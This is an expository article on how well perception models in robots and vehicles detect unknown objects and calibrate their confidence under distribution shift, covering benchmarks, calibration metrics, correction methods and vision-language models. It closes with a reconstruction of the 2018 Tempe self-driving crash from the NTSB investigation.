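### The FindMeIfYouCan benchmark

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that counts both mislabelled and ignored objects. It builds on a 2022 benchmark by Du and colleagues, which used detectors trained on either Pascal VOC or BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. Those detectors processed photographs from two general collections, COCO and Open Images. The photographs were supposed to contain none of the classes the detectors had been trained on, so every box the detectors drew counted as an error. Evaluators then measured how well an unfamiliarity score separated these boxes from boxes on familiar images.

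Montoya and colleagues found that some of the photographs did contain known classes, including 106 with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables. They also found that the results excluded images in which a detector drew no box. Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes drew no box above its threshold in 59% of the Open Images photographs and 45% of those from COCO, so its published results on Open Images were based on about 40% of the images.

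The new benchmark excludes photographs that contain known classes, which were removed first by label and then by hand. It divides the photographs for the Pascal VOC detectors into a near group, with objects that resemble a known class, and a far group, with the rest. The near objects include zebras (which resemble horses), foxes and bears (dogs), laptops (televisions) and beds (couches). The photographs for the driving detectors are called "farther" because CLIP, a model that can compare images by content, rated them as less similar to the training data. After some photographs were added, the benchmark has 2,082 near, 2,117 far and 3,568 farther images.

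The team tested two versions of Faster R-CNN, the faster detector YOLOv8 and the transformer RT-DETR, each with several unfamiliarity scores. A box locates an unknown object if their IoU is at least 0.5. The score then either flags the object as unknown or leaves it with a known label. An object that no box locates counts as ignored. The table gives the share of unknown objects in the COCO photographs that kept a known label, with the least effective score first and the most effective second. The Faster R-CNN row is for the standard version.

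| Detector | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 44.6% → 14.3% | 20.6% → 8.7% | 4.3% → 0.7% |
| YOLOv8 | 43.6% → 24.9% | 23.2% → 11.4% | 5.3% → 0.1% |
| RT-DETR | 23.8% → 0.8% | 7.5% → 0.4% | 28.6% → 0.2% |

The least effective scores flagged at most 3% of the objects, so the first figure in each pair is close to what the detector does on its own. Two of the three detectors each labelled nearly half of the near unknowns as known objects. The second figures are much lower, but they don't show how many of the other objects the system found. With its most effective score, RT-DETR flagged 23% of the near unknowns and mislabelled 0.8%. It ignored the remaining 76%, and no unfamiliarity score could have changed that.

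Near unknowns were easier to find but also easier to confuse with known objects. On average across the detectors, the scores correctly flagged about 14% of near unknowns. For farther unknowns, scores that use the logits flagged about 3% on average, and those that use only features or other internal values flagged about 9%. Montoya and colleagues point out that in image classification, by contrast, classes close to the known ones are the hardest to recognise as new. They suggest that the results differ because detectors must also locate objects. A detector that can find horses can presumably find a zebra's outline, but nothing in its training resembles an unknown object of a very different shape.

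RT-DETR is an exception to the trend, as it gave known labels to more than a quarter of the farther objects in COCO. The detectors tested on the farther group also had different training data and were less accurate even on known classes, so the objects are not the only difference between the groups. Comparing near with far is fairer because the same detectors processed both, and the share of mislabelled objects fell by roughly half or more from near to far in every row.

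The older measure can be high even when a system finds few unknown objects. One score, computed from activations inside Faster R-CNN, reached an AUROC of 97.7% on the farther Open Images photographs but flagged only 3.4% of the unknown objects in them. The score was very good at recognising wrong boxes, but the detector had drawn no box around most of the objects. A score that works for one detector also may not work for another. On the near COCO photographs, the energy score flagged 25% of the unknown objects for Faster R-CNN and none for RT-DETR, while the nearest-neighbour score flagged 5% and 23%.

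All these shares depend on the detectors' confidence thresholds, which the team set to maximise performance on known classes. A lower threshold would leave more boxes to score. The photographs also show animals, food and household objects, mostly in scenes unlike a road, so the figures don't measure how often a driving detector would ignore debris on a motorway.

### Detectors with an "unknown" label

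Some detectors learn to output "unknown" as an extra label, which reduces the confusion but leaves much of it. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (Sarkar, Chudasama and colleagues, 2024) compares several such detectors on 5,000 Pascal VOC images mixed with 5,000 COCO images that contain 20 further classes. An ordinary Faster R-CNN gave unknown objects a known label 15,118 times. OpenDet, which has an "unknown" label, did so 11,286 times, a quarter fewer. Its average precision on the unknown objects was 15%, and fell to 4% on a larger mixture with 60 further classes. OpenDet's remaining errors included labelling a zebra as a horse, the same kind of confusion as in FindMeIfYouCan.

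Detectors can also confuse known and unknown objects because of how they generate boxes. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Proposals*, observed that existing methods judge each of the many overlapping boxes on an object separately. A slight shift in a box's edge can change the result, so the same object may be labelled both known and unknown, and removing duplicate boxes, as detectors usually do, doesn't reliably resolve the contradiction. Their detector groups overlapping boxes and makes one decision for the whole region, using a version of the energy score. Because very large logits make the score unstable, the detector first rescales them to a fixed overall size. On a measure that combines performance on known and unknown objects, it beat the second-best method by an average of 6.83%.

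*Beyond Known Objects* (2026) uses two scores to recover objects that a confidence threshold alone would discard. A box with high confidence counts as a known object, and one with low confidence but high objectness counts as unknown. This helps only if the objectness score is high for objects unlike those in the training data. Test sets are also still small. The paper's new one has 1,853 unknown objects in 890 images, compared with 431 in 504 images for an earlier one.

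### Calibration when position counts

Once a box passes the overlap cut-off, D-ECE, the version of ECE for detectors, takes no account of how well it fits. Oksuz and colleagues proposed a measure that takes position into account, the localisation-aware ECE (LaECE). For one class it is

$$\text{LaECE}_c = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{prec}_m \times \text{IoU}_m\bigr|$$

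where prec_m is the share of correct boxes in bin m and IoU_m is the average overlap of those correct boxes. If a bin has an average score of 0.8, and 80% of its boxes are correct with an average IoU of 0.75, D-ECE finds no error. LaECE compares 0.8 with 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and finds overconfidence of 0.2. The final figure is the average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, provided that it is on the list.

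Like D-ECE, LaECE depends on which boxes the evaluator keeps. Oksuz and colleagues showed this by adding one-pixel boxes with a score of 0 to a detector's output. These boxes are perfectly calibrated because they are always wrong and their confidence is 0. LaECE improved as they added more boxes, although the detector was no better. Real detectors can produce a similar effect. ATSS, for example, output 86 boxes per image on photographs with 7.3 objects on average.

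In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) showed that the choice of threshold can change which method appears better calibrated. Many studies measure D-ECE only on boxes with scores above 0.3. At that threshold, Cal-DETR had the lowest error of the methods they compared, but at every other threshold they tried, an ordinary detector with a simple correction did better. They recommend choosing a threshold for each detector using a single measure that penalises false boxes, missed objects and poorly positioned boxes.

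They also proposed LaECE₀, a variant that drops the overlap cut-off. Their example is an image with two detected cars, whose boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The table shows the score each box would need for zero error. The first two measures use a cut-off of 0.5.

| Measure | Box with IoU 0.74 | Box with IoU 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | 1 | 0 |
| LaECE | 0.74 | 0 |
| LaECE₀ | 0.74 | 0.48 |

D-ECE and LaECE both require a score of 0 for the second box, although there is a car there. LaECE₀ avoids this, but it changes what the score means. A detector calibrated by LaECE₀ may give 0.5 to a box that certainly contains a pedestrian but fits badly. It may also give 0.5 to each box in a group where half fit perfectly and half contain nothing. A planner should probably brake for the pedestrian, but it can't distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

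Detection transformers (DETRs) output a fixed number of boxes for every image, such as 300 or 900, however many objects there are, which also raises the question of which boxes to trust. During training, an algorithm matches each labelled object to the one box that best fits its label and position. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Quantifying the Reliability of Predictions in Detection Transformers*, found that usually one box per object has a well-calibrated score. The other boxes on the object are often accurately placed too, but their low scores don't reflect this. Including them makes a detector look badly calibrated, while a score threshold close to 1 can make the calibration error look tiny by discarding nearly every box.

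Park and colleagues therefore measure calibration over the real objects instead of the boxes. For each object, they add up the squared differences between the class scores and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Scores of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for a pedestrian, a cyclist and a car give an error of 0.015 if the object is a pedestrian. An object without a matching box has an error of 1, so raising the threshold until objects lose their boxes makes the result worse. The best threshold was around 0.3 for three of the four DETR models tested, but closer to 0.5 for UP-DETR. The measure still covers only objects that people have labelled with a class on the list, so ignoring an unknown object doesn't affect it.

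The scores of the leftover boxes gave some warning of poor performance. On COCO photographs, the scores tended to be higher where a model performed poorly, with correlations between score and performance of −0.57 to −0.61. On street scenes with simulated fog, the correlations were only −0.18 to −0.24, so the warning was weakest in the conditions least like the training data.

### Detectors that take their labels from free text

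Open-vocabulary detectors have no fixed list of labels. A user types a query such as "a dog", and the detector scores each region by how closely its features match those of the text. This removes one cause of wrong labels, since an engineer can add "elephant" without retraining the model. But someone still has to anticipate that an elephant might appear, or use a query general enough to cover anything.

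Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested how scores change when the query becomes more general but the image and box stay the same. For large objects in eight classes, the average score of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, fell from 0.40 for the specific name to 0.19 for "an object". With a threshold of 0.3, an object with these average scores would pass under its specific name but fail under the general one. An engineer would need the general query to find unknown objects, but this detector's scores are lowest for that query.

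The scores also depended on size. In all three detectors that Soon and Hsieh tested, small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) scored much lower than large ones (96 by 96 or more) with the same form of query:

| Detector | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| YOLO-World | 0.15 | 0.62 |

They attribute the effect to how the detectors compute a region's features. Averaging over fewer pixels makes the features noisier and so less similar to those of the matching text. They found the same pattern for Grounding DINO on a dataset with 1,203 categories, and it was strongest for the rarest ones.

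These detectors were underconfident. For small objects, their average score was 0.38 below the share of boxes that were correct, and for large objects it was 0.21 below. A robot using them would probably miss more objects, since a threshold of 0.3 would discard many correct boxes around small or distant things. Even the best possible separate threshold for small objects barely improved the balance between correct and false boxes, because their scores were similar.

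## Are current models still overconfident, and does correcting their scores help?

Some recent image classifiers are underconfident on familiar images, but most of the models tested remain or become overconfident under distribution shift. Correcting the scores after training usually works on data similar to those used to fit the correction, but is unreliable on other data. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers because testing calibration requires many labelled outputs, which are much easier to collect from photographs than from robots.

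### From overconfidence to underconfidence

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the newer, more accurate networks of the time were overconfident. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that the leading image classifiers, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors, and that their calibration suffered less under distribution shift.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that the newer models they tested gave scores that were too low for their accuracy, whereas older models had typically been overconfident. They tested one trained model from each of six families on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three families were older (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer), and three were what they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), although ConvNeXt dates from 2022.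 ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images, with an ECE of 0.094. The Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

They also tested the models on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Of these, 95 have artificial damage of 19 kinds (such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression), each at five strengths. The other two contain real photographs. Researchers collected ImageNet-V2 later, using ImageNet's original procedure, and chose the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

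That fall is weak evidence that the models adjust their confidence to the shift. Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which worsens calibration in an overconfident model and improves it in an underconfident one. For example, a model with 86% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.77 is underconfident by 0.09. If a shift reduces these figures to 76% and 0.74, the gap shrinks to 0.02, even though the model's confidence has barely changed. Hekler and colleagues also explain the fall this way, saying that the shift partly offsets the initial underconfidence.

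The pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained models from four of the families on four medical datasets, which contained breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin lesion pictures and retinal scans and ranged from 780 to 109,309 images. The two convolutional families, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformer families on all four datasets. When the researchers degraded the skin images, calibration error rose with classification error for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the robustness on ImageNet came mainly from pretraining on vast amounts of similar data. A company that adapts a public model to a few thousand pictures of its own warehouse is probably closer to the medical case than to ImageNet.

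Hekler and colleagues did not test what made the newer models underconfident. Label smoothing may be one cause. This common training technique takes a small amount of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.05, the target is 0.955 for the correct class and 0.005 for each of the others. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the correct class's logit is 5.25 above the others, whereas without smoothing the loss keeps falling as that lead grows.

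For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or geographic location. Among models trained from scratch, those trained with both label smoothing and a penalty on confident outputs had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on seven of the eight tasks before any correction of their scores. But methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data, as one would expect if they lower the scores on all images alike.

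Small differences in ECE are weak evidence that one model is better calibrated than another. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) shows that ECE can rank models wrongly because it depends on the choice of bins and on how each model's scores are spread. But Hekler and colleagues checked their own results with two measures that need no bins and found the same pattern.

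### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by the same number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence score, and one below 1 raises it. For the logits 4, 1 and 0, the pedestrian's score is 0.936 at T = 1, 0.74 at T = 2 and 0.997 at T = 0.5. The order of the logits stays the same, so the label doesn't change, but after the correction a wrong label's score may fall below the threshold at which the machine acts on it.

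Engineers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples they kept out of training. Suppose a two-class model gives its chosen class a logit 4 higher than the other class's on every such example, so its score is 0.98, but it is right on only 80% of them. The best temperature is 2.89, which lowers the score to 0.80. If accuracy later drops to 60% in fog and the logits don't change, the corrected score is still 0.80 and the model is overconfident by 0.20.

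On familiar ImageNet photographs, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. Under severe image damage, however, it made EVA's calibration worse, raising ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest strengths. Three more elaborate corrections also made it worse. EVA was underconfident on familiar images, so its fitted temperature was presumably below 1 and raised its scores. This removed underconfidence that would have offset some of the effect of the damage. Temperature scaling also raised ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A. Even so, the newer models had lower calibration errors after correction than the older ones under severe shift.

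Temperature scaling made almost no difference under shift in tests on satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 frozen networks, each with a newly trained last layer. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The team fitted each temperature on 400 clean images, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. At the third of five cloud strengths, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling changed the ECE of the satellite group from 0.400 to 0.403 and that of the photograph group from 0.241 to 0.251. Both groups already had an ECE below 0.04 on clean images, so there was little for the fitted temperatures to correct.

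Calibration on clean images was also almost no help in choosing a network. Its rank correlation with calibration under that level of cloud was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite group's internal features changed less when the images deteriorated, which may be why its errors were larger, since the last layer received little sign that anything was wrong. This is only a correlation, and one network in the group had features that changed similarly little but was the least overconfident of all.

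### New kinds of familiar objects

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) studied a shift that, unlike cloud and blur, doesn't change how an image looks. They trained networks to recognise broad categories and tested them on kinds left out of training. For example, a network might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, then receive a picture of a ship. Unlike the unknown objects in the previous section, the ship has a correct label among the network's categories.

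The table shows their results for one network, ResNet-50. Each pair of accuracy or confidence figures lists the result for kinds in the training data first, then the result for new kinds. The last column shows the ECE on new kinds before and after temperature scaling.

| Categories | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE on new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 broad ImageNet categories | 91% → 61% | 93% → 82% | 0.217 → 0.178 |
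| 17 categories of living things | 89% → 57% | 93% → 84% | 0.276 → 0.196 |
| 26 categories of man-made things | 84% → 45% | 88% → 72% | 0.265 → 0.187 |
| 25 orders of plants and animals | 76% → 64% | 87% → 83% | 0.193 → 0.083 |

Su and colleagues tested whether any loss of accuracy would have this effect by damaging images of familiar kinds until accuracy had fallen by the same amount. The damage lowered average confidence by 17.3 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for the new kinds. A warning based on low confidence would therefore work better for a dirty lens than for an unfamiliar model of forklift.

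Temperature scaling helped on all four datasets but left the ECE on new kinds far above the ECE on familiar ones. A temperature fitted to the new kinds closed most of the gap, but an engineer would have to know which inputs were new to use it. The unfamiliarity scores from the previous section did little to identify them. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar kinds, the maximum softmax score flagged only 12% to 16% of new kinds on the first three datasets and 6% on the fourth. The Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than chance, because a network that learns only broad labels produces similar features for everything in a category.

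Confidence scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it rescales the scores but largely preserves their order.

More variety in the training data reduced the problem. Networks stayed well calibrated on new kinds of dog after training on 117 other kinds, and were most overconfident for categories with few kinds. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues raised the number of kinds per category from one to four while keeping the number of images per category fixed, and the difference in expected calibration error between new and familiar kinds fell from 31 to 23 percentage points. For a warehouse robot, pictures of several different forklifts would probably help more than the same number of pictures of one.

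They trained their main models from scratch, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is in current practice. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the difference in ECE on the 25 ImageNet categories from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Their small ConvNeXt, trained from scratch, was overconfident by about four points even on familiar kinds, while the larger pretrained ConvNeXt tested by Hekler and colleagues was underconfident. Architecture alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

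### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that perform the same task. Engineers train the members separately, usually from different random starting points, run them all on each input and average their scores:

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

Here M is the number of members and p_k^(m) is the score that member m gives to class k. If two members score "pedestrian" at 0.98 and 0.95, but a third scores "cyclist" highest and "pedestrian" at only 0.20, the average for "pedestrian" is 0.71. The highest average score cannot exceed the average of the members' highest scores, and it is lower whenever the members rank different classes first, so disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. Confidence stays high when all the members make the same confident mistake, and an ensemble needs roughly M times as much computation as a single model.

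Roschewitz and colleagues formed ensembles from random combinations of three of their trained models. These were better calibrated under shift than single models, whichever correction the team applied. Correcting each member's temperature before averaging worked better under shift, while correcting the average afterwards was usually better on familiar data. The likely reason is that averaging lowers the scores of members that are already well calibrated, which leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident on familiar images and so less prone to overconfidence when conditions change. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes this protection, as it seems to have done for EVA.

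The best results came from ensembles of models adapted from large pretrained ones. For single models, it also helped to add pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used to fit the correction. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough to improve calibration on shifted data, even for medical scans, though it sometimes made calibration considerably worse on familiar data. In ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration on both shifted and familiar data.

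Lehmann and colleagues had less success with ensembles. They trained five versions of the last layer on top of one frozen network. For a network called Prithvi, this lowered the ECE by 0.026 under moderate cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. All five members received the same features, so they could not recover anything the frozen network had lost. The members in the larger study were whole models, often with different architectures, which probably made their errors less alike. The two studies also tested different shifts, and average accuracy under the heaviest cloud was only 15%. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, which represents many possible functions instead of one, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

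### A rescue robot's perception, from simulation to reality

Engineers often train robots in simulation, so moving them to the real world creates a distribution shift. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (August 2026), Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues reported on two perception models for a four-legged search-and-rescue robot. They used 1,240 images, some rendered from a simulated disaster arena and the rest photographed in a physical copy of it.

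The first model classifies small patches of ground as bare ground, grass, gravel or wood. It was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.385 on simulated images and 0.403 on real ones. It classified about 60% of the simulated patches and 58% of the real ones correctly. The difference in ECE may be chance, since the plausible range for the change was −0.022 to +0.059 after the team accounted for the similarity between patches from the same photograph.

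The second model, a version of YOLOv8, marks the area that each object or type of terrain covers. Its ECE fell from 0.448 in simulation to 0.035 on real images, but it labelled only 1% of the pixels in the real images, compared with 6% in simulation. It was right on 98.5% of the pixels that counted towards the score. The score excluded the rest of the scene, so a robot that relied on this model would have had well-calibrated information about very little of it.

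Corrections fitted in simulation had opposite effects on the two models. Isotonic regression, which replaces each score with a value from a fitted curve that never decreases, reduced the terrain classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) on real images by 82%. Temperature scaling increased YOLOv8's ECE 18-fold. Argüello Ron and colleagues attribute the increase to a change in the distribution of YOLOv8's scores between simulation and reality. Both settings used the same arena, so a robot sent to an unfamiliar disaster site would face a larger shift.

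### Vision-language models

Robots increasingly use vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. Researchers get a confidence score either from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer or by asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. On 2,000 questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 0.999 but was right only 55.6% of the time, for an ECE of 0.443. Its scores were almost constant, so a robot couldn't use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. A much smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, was also overconfident, with an ECE of 0.228, but its scores varied enough to carry some information.

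Errors of perception seem to cause many of these models' confident mistakes. *VL-Calibration* (2026) includes a manual review of 1,000 answers. Most of the confident wrong answers described things that were not in the image or misdescribed things that were. In the rest, the model had relied on what is usually true instead of on the picture. The paper's method trains models to separate confidence in what an image shows from confidence in their reasoning. It lowers ECE, but *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that this doesn't make a model's stated confidence reflect the steps that led to its answer. The connection was weakest for the visual steps.

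Newer models make fewer mistakes, but vision is still their weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs with no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when a model had to be right four times on each of four similar tasks. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions or directions and wrong counts. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical tasks but only 3 on visual ones.

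These figures measure accuracy and consistency. The test recorded no confidence scores, so it can't show whether the models were overconfident. Kelly and colleagues checked how often wrong answers included an expression of doubt. The share was 39% for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, but without the same figures for correct answers, this may reflect style more than any awareness of error. Asking a model the same question several times is one possible safeguard, but it wouldn't expose errors on tasks that a model got wrong on all six attempts, which made up roughly half of the shortfall. The team also selected tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results are weak evidence of how often errors occur in ordinary use.

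### Models that output movements

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. They don't have to output boxes or labels, so there may be no separate perception score to calibrate. Researchers instead compare a model's confidence in its next movement with how often the robot completes the task.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and actual success rate, of four models in simulation, with 500 trials for each set of tasks. One model, OpenVLA, describes a movement by seven values, such as the rotation of the wrist and the opening of the gripper, and computes a probability for each possible setting. Zollo and Zemel took the highest probability for each value and used the average of the seven as the model's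 confidence. For OpenVLA and one other model, the ECE tended to be lower on tasks with fewer failures, but the other two showed no clear pattern.

Calibration improved until about halfway through a task and then levelled off or worsened. A robot that has knocked over the bottle it was meant to pick up may be unable to complete the task, but the model can still be highly confident about where to move the arm next. *CalVLA* (2026) attributes this to imitation training, which teaches a model to reproduce demonstrated movements but not to predict whether they will succeed. High confidence in a movement is therefore no evidence that the model has perceived the scene correctly.

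Zollo and Zemel tried two corrections. The first averaged OpenVLA's confidence scores across 20 rewordings of the instruction, which reduced its ECE by up to about 40%. The second corrected the score for each of the seven values separately, because some were up to twice as badly calibrated as others. This reduced ECE by almost 20% in some cases. Both tests used simulated tasks similar to the training tasks, so they don't show how well the corrections would work under distribution shift.

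Other studies test whether a score ranks risky situations above safe ones. This differs from calibration, because a score can rank situations well and still be far too high or too low as a probability. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) measured the rank correlation between a model's average uncertainty on a task and its failure rate. The best score based on disagreement between two separately trained models had a correlation of 0.75. Two scores that used only the entropy or perplexity of the vision-language part had correlations of about −0.1, so they were useless as warnings. *VLAConf* (2026) handles ranking and calibration in separate steps. It first scores how well successful demonstrations support the current situation, then uses recorded outcomes to convert that score into a probability of success.

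*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) also trains on outcomes, but updates the estimate throughout the task. Success is known only at the end, so the method adjusts the confidence at each step towards the confidence at the next, and the confidence at the last step towards the actual result. The paper proves that the ideal estimate under its measure equals the model's value function, which here is the probability of eventual success from the current situation. The method improved on earlier ones in simulation and on data from real robots. With this training, even the probabilities of single movements gave competitive estimates of success, so those probabilities contain useful information that simpler corrections had failed to extract.

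## How have perception errors led to injuries, and what could investigators establish?

Investigators have produced almost second-by-second timelines of two accidents involving perception errors. In 2018 a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2023 a driverless taxi dragged another pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. The sensors detected the person in both cases, but the software acted on wrong or unstable information about what or where she was. The published timelines contain no confidence scores, so they can't show whether the perception models were overconfident or only wrong.

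### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in the car, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign blame.

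The system combined data from one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path as follows.

1. The label usually came with a goal. The system generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it, and it could assume the same of a bicycle.
2. The system combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to generate possible paths.
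3. When the label changed, the system discarded the tracking history and started again from the new label's goal.
4. An object labelled "other" had no goal. The system treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The system could still predict that such a person would cross, using her measured speed, but only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian. It never gave the woman in Tempe that label. The NTSB reconstructed this sequence from the recorded data:

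| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
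| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Nearly every time the system changed the label, it reset its prediction to "stationary". When a label lasted a little longer, the system predicted movement along the left lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles. Each prediction was reasonable for its label, since neither a stationary object in the next lane nor a bicycle riding along that lane would be in the car's way. But no prediction put the woman in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

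Her earlier positions would have shown where she was going, however the system labelled her. At 1.3 metres a second, the average for moving pedestrians in nuScenes, she would have covered 3.4 metres between the first lidar detection and the first "bicycle" label. The lanes there were 4.1 metres wide. The system detected her position repeatedly during that time, but it discarded the record with each new label.

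### How an uncertain label becomes a confident mistake

A planner that treats each label as certain can act on a wrong label even when the classifier gave it a low score. For example, a classifier might score an object 0.40 for vehicle, 0.35 for other and 0.25 for pedestrian. If the scores shift slightly in the next frame to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, the top label switches from vehicle to other.

If the planner receives only the top label, it predicts in the first frame that the object will drive along its lane and in the second that it will stay still. In both frames, the classifier gave a one in four chance that the object was a pedestrian, who might step into the road, but neither prediction accounts for that possibility. A planner that received all three scores could have slowed the vehicle because of that chance alone.

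These scores are invented, because the NTSB's table lists only labels. The real scores may have been high each time, which would mean that the model was overconfident even as it repeatedly switched labels. They may also have been low, in which case they correctly indicated uncertainty and the system's design discarded that information. A planner that always acts on the top label will do so however low the score is. Even without scores, the system could have used the repeated switching as a sign of uncertainty.

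### The second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system still misclassified her but now predicted her path correctly. It had planned to steer around her to the right, but no longer had room to do so. It detected an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, the system first suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the system braked up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually,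 without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The speeds in the NTSB table can be used to estimate roughly how much stopping distance was lost to each delay, ignoring any lag in the brakes. At about 71 km/h, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop within its braking limits. It was still that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the collision, when the system predicted that a bicycle would continue along the left lane. By the time the system predicted a collision, the car had only 22 metres left.

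Braking within the limits from that moment would have lowered the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 56 km/h. If braking had built up at 20 m/s³, the faster rate Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. Suppressing braking for a second therefore probably made the impact worse, but by then the wrong path predictions had left too little time to stop.

The one-second suppression period ended 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman. The system then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and did not brake until 0.7 seconds after it.

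### What the NTSB concluded about Tempe

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down at it from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

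The NTSB attributed three contributing causes to Uber's poor safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes with supervising a machine that usually works. The other contributing causes were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

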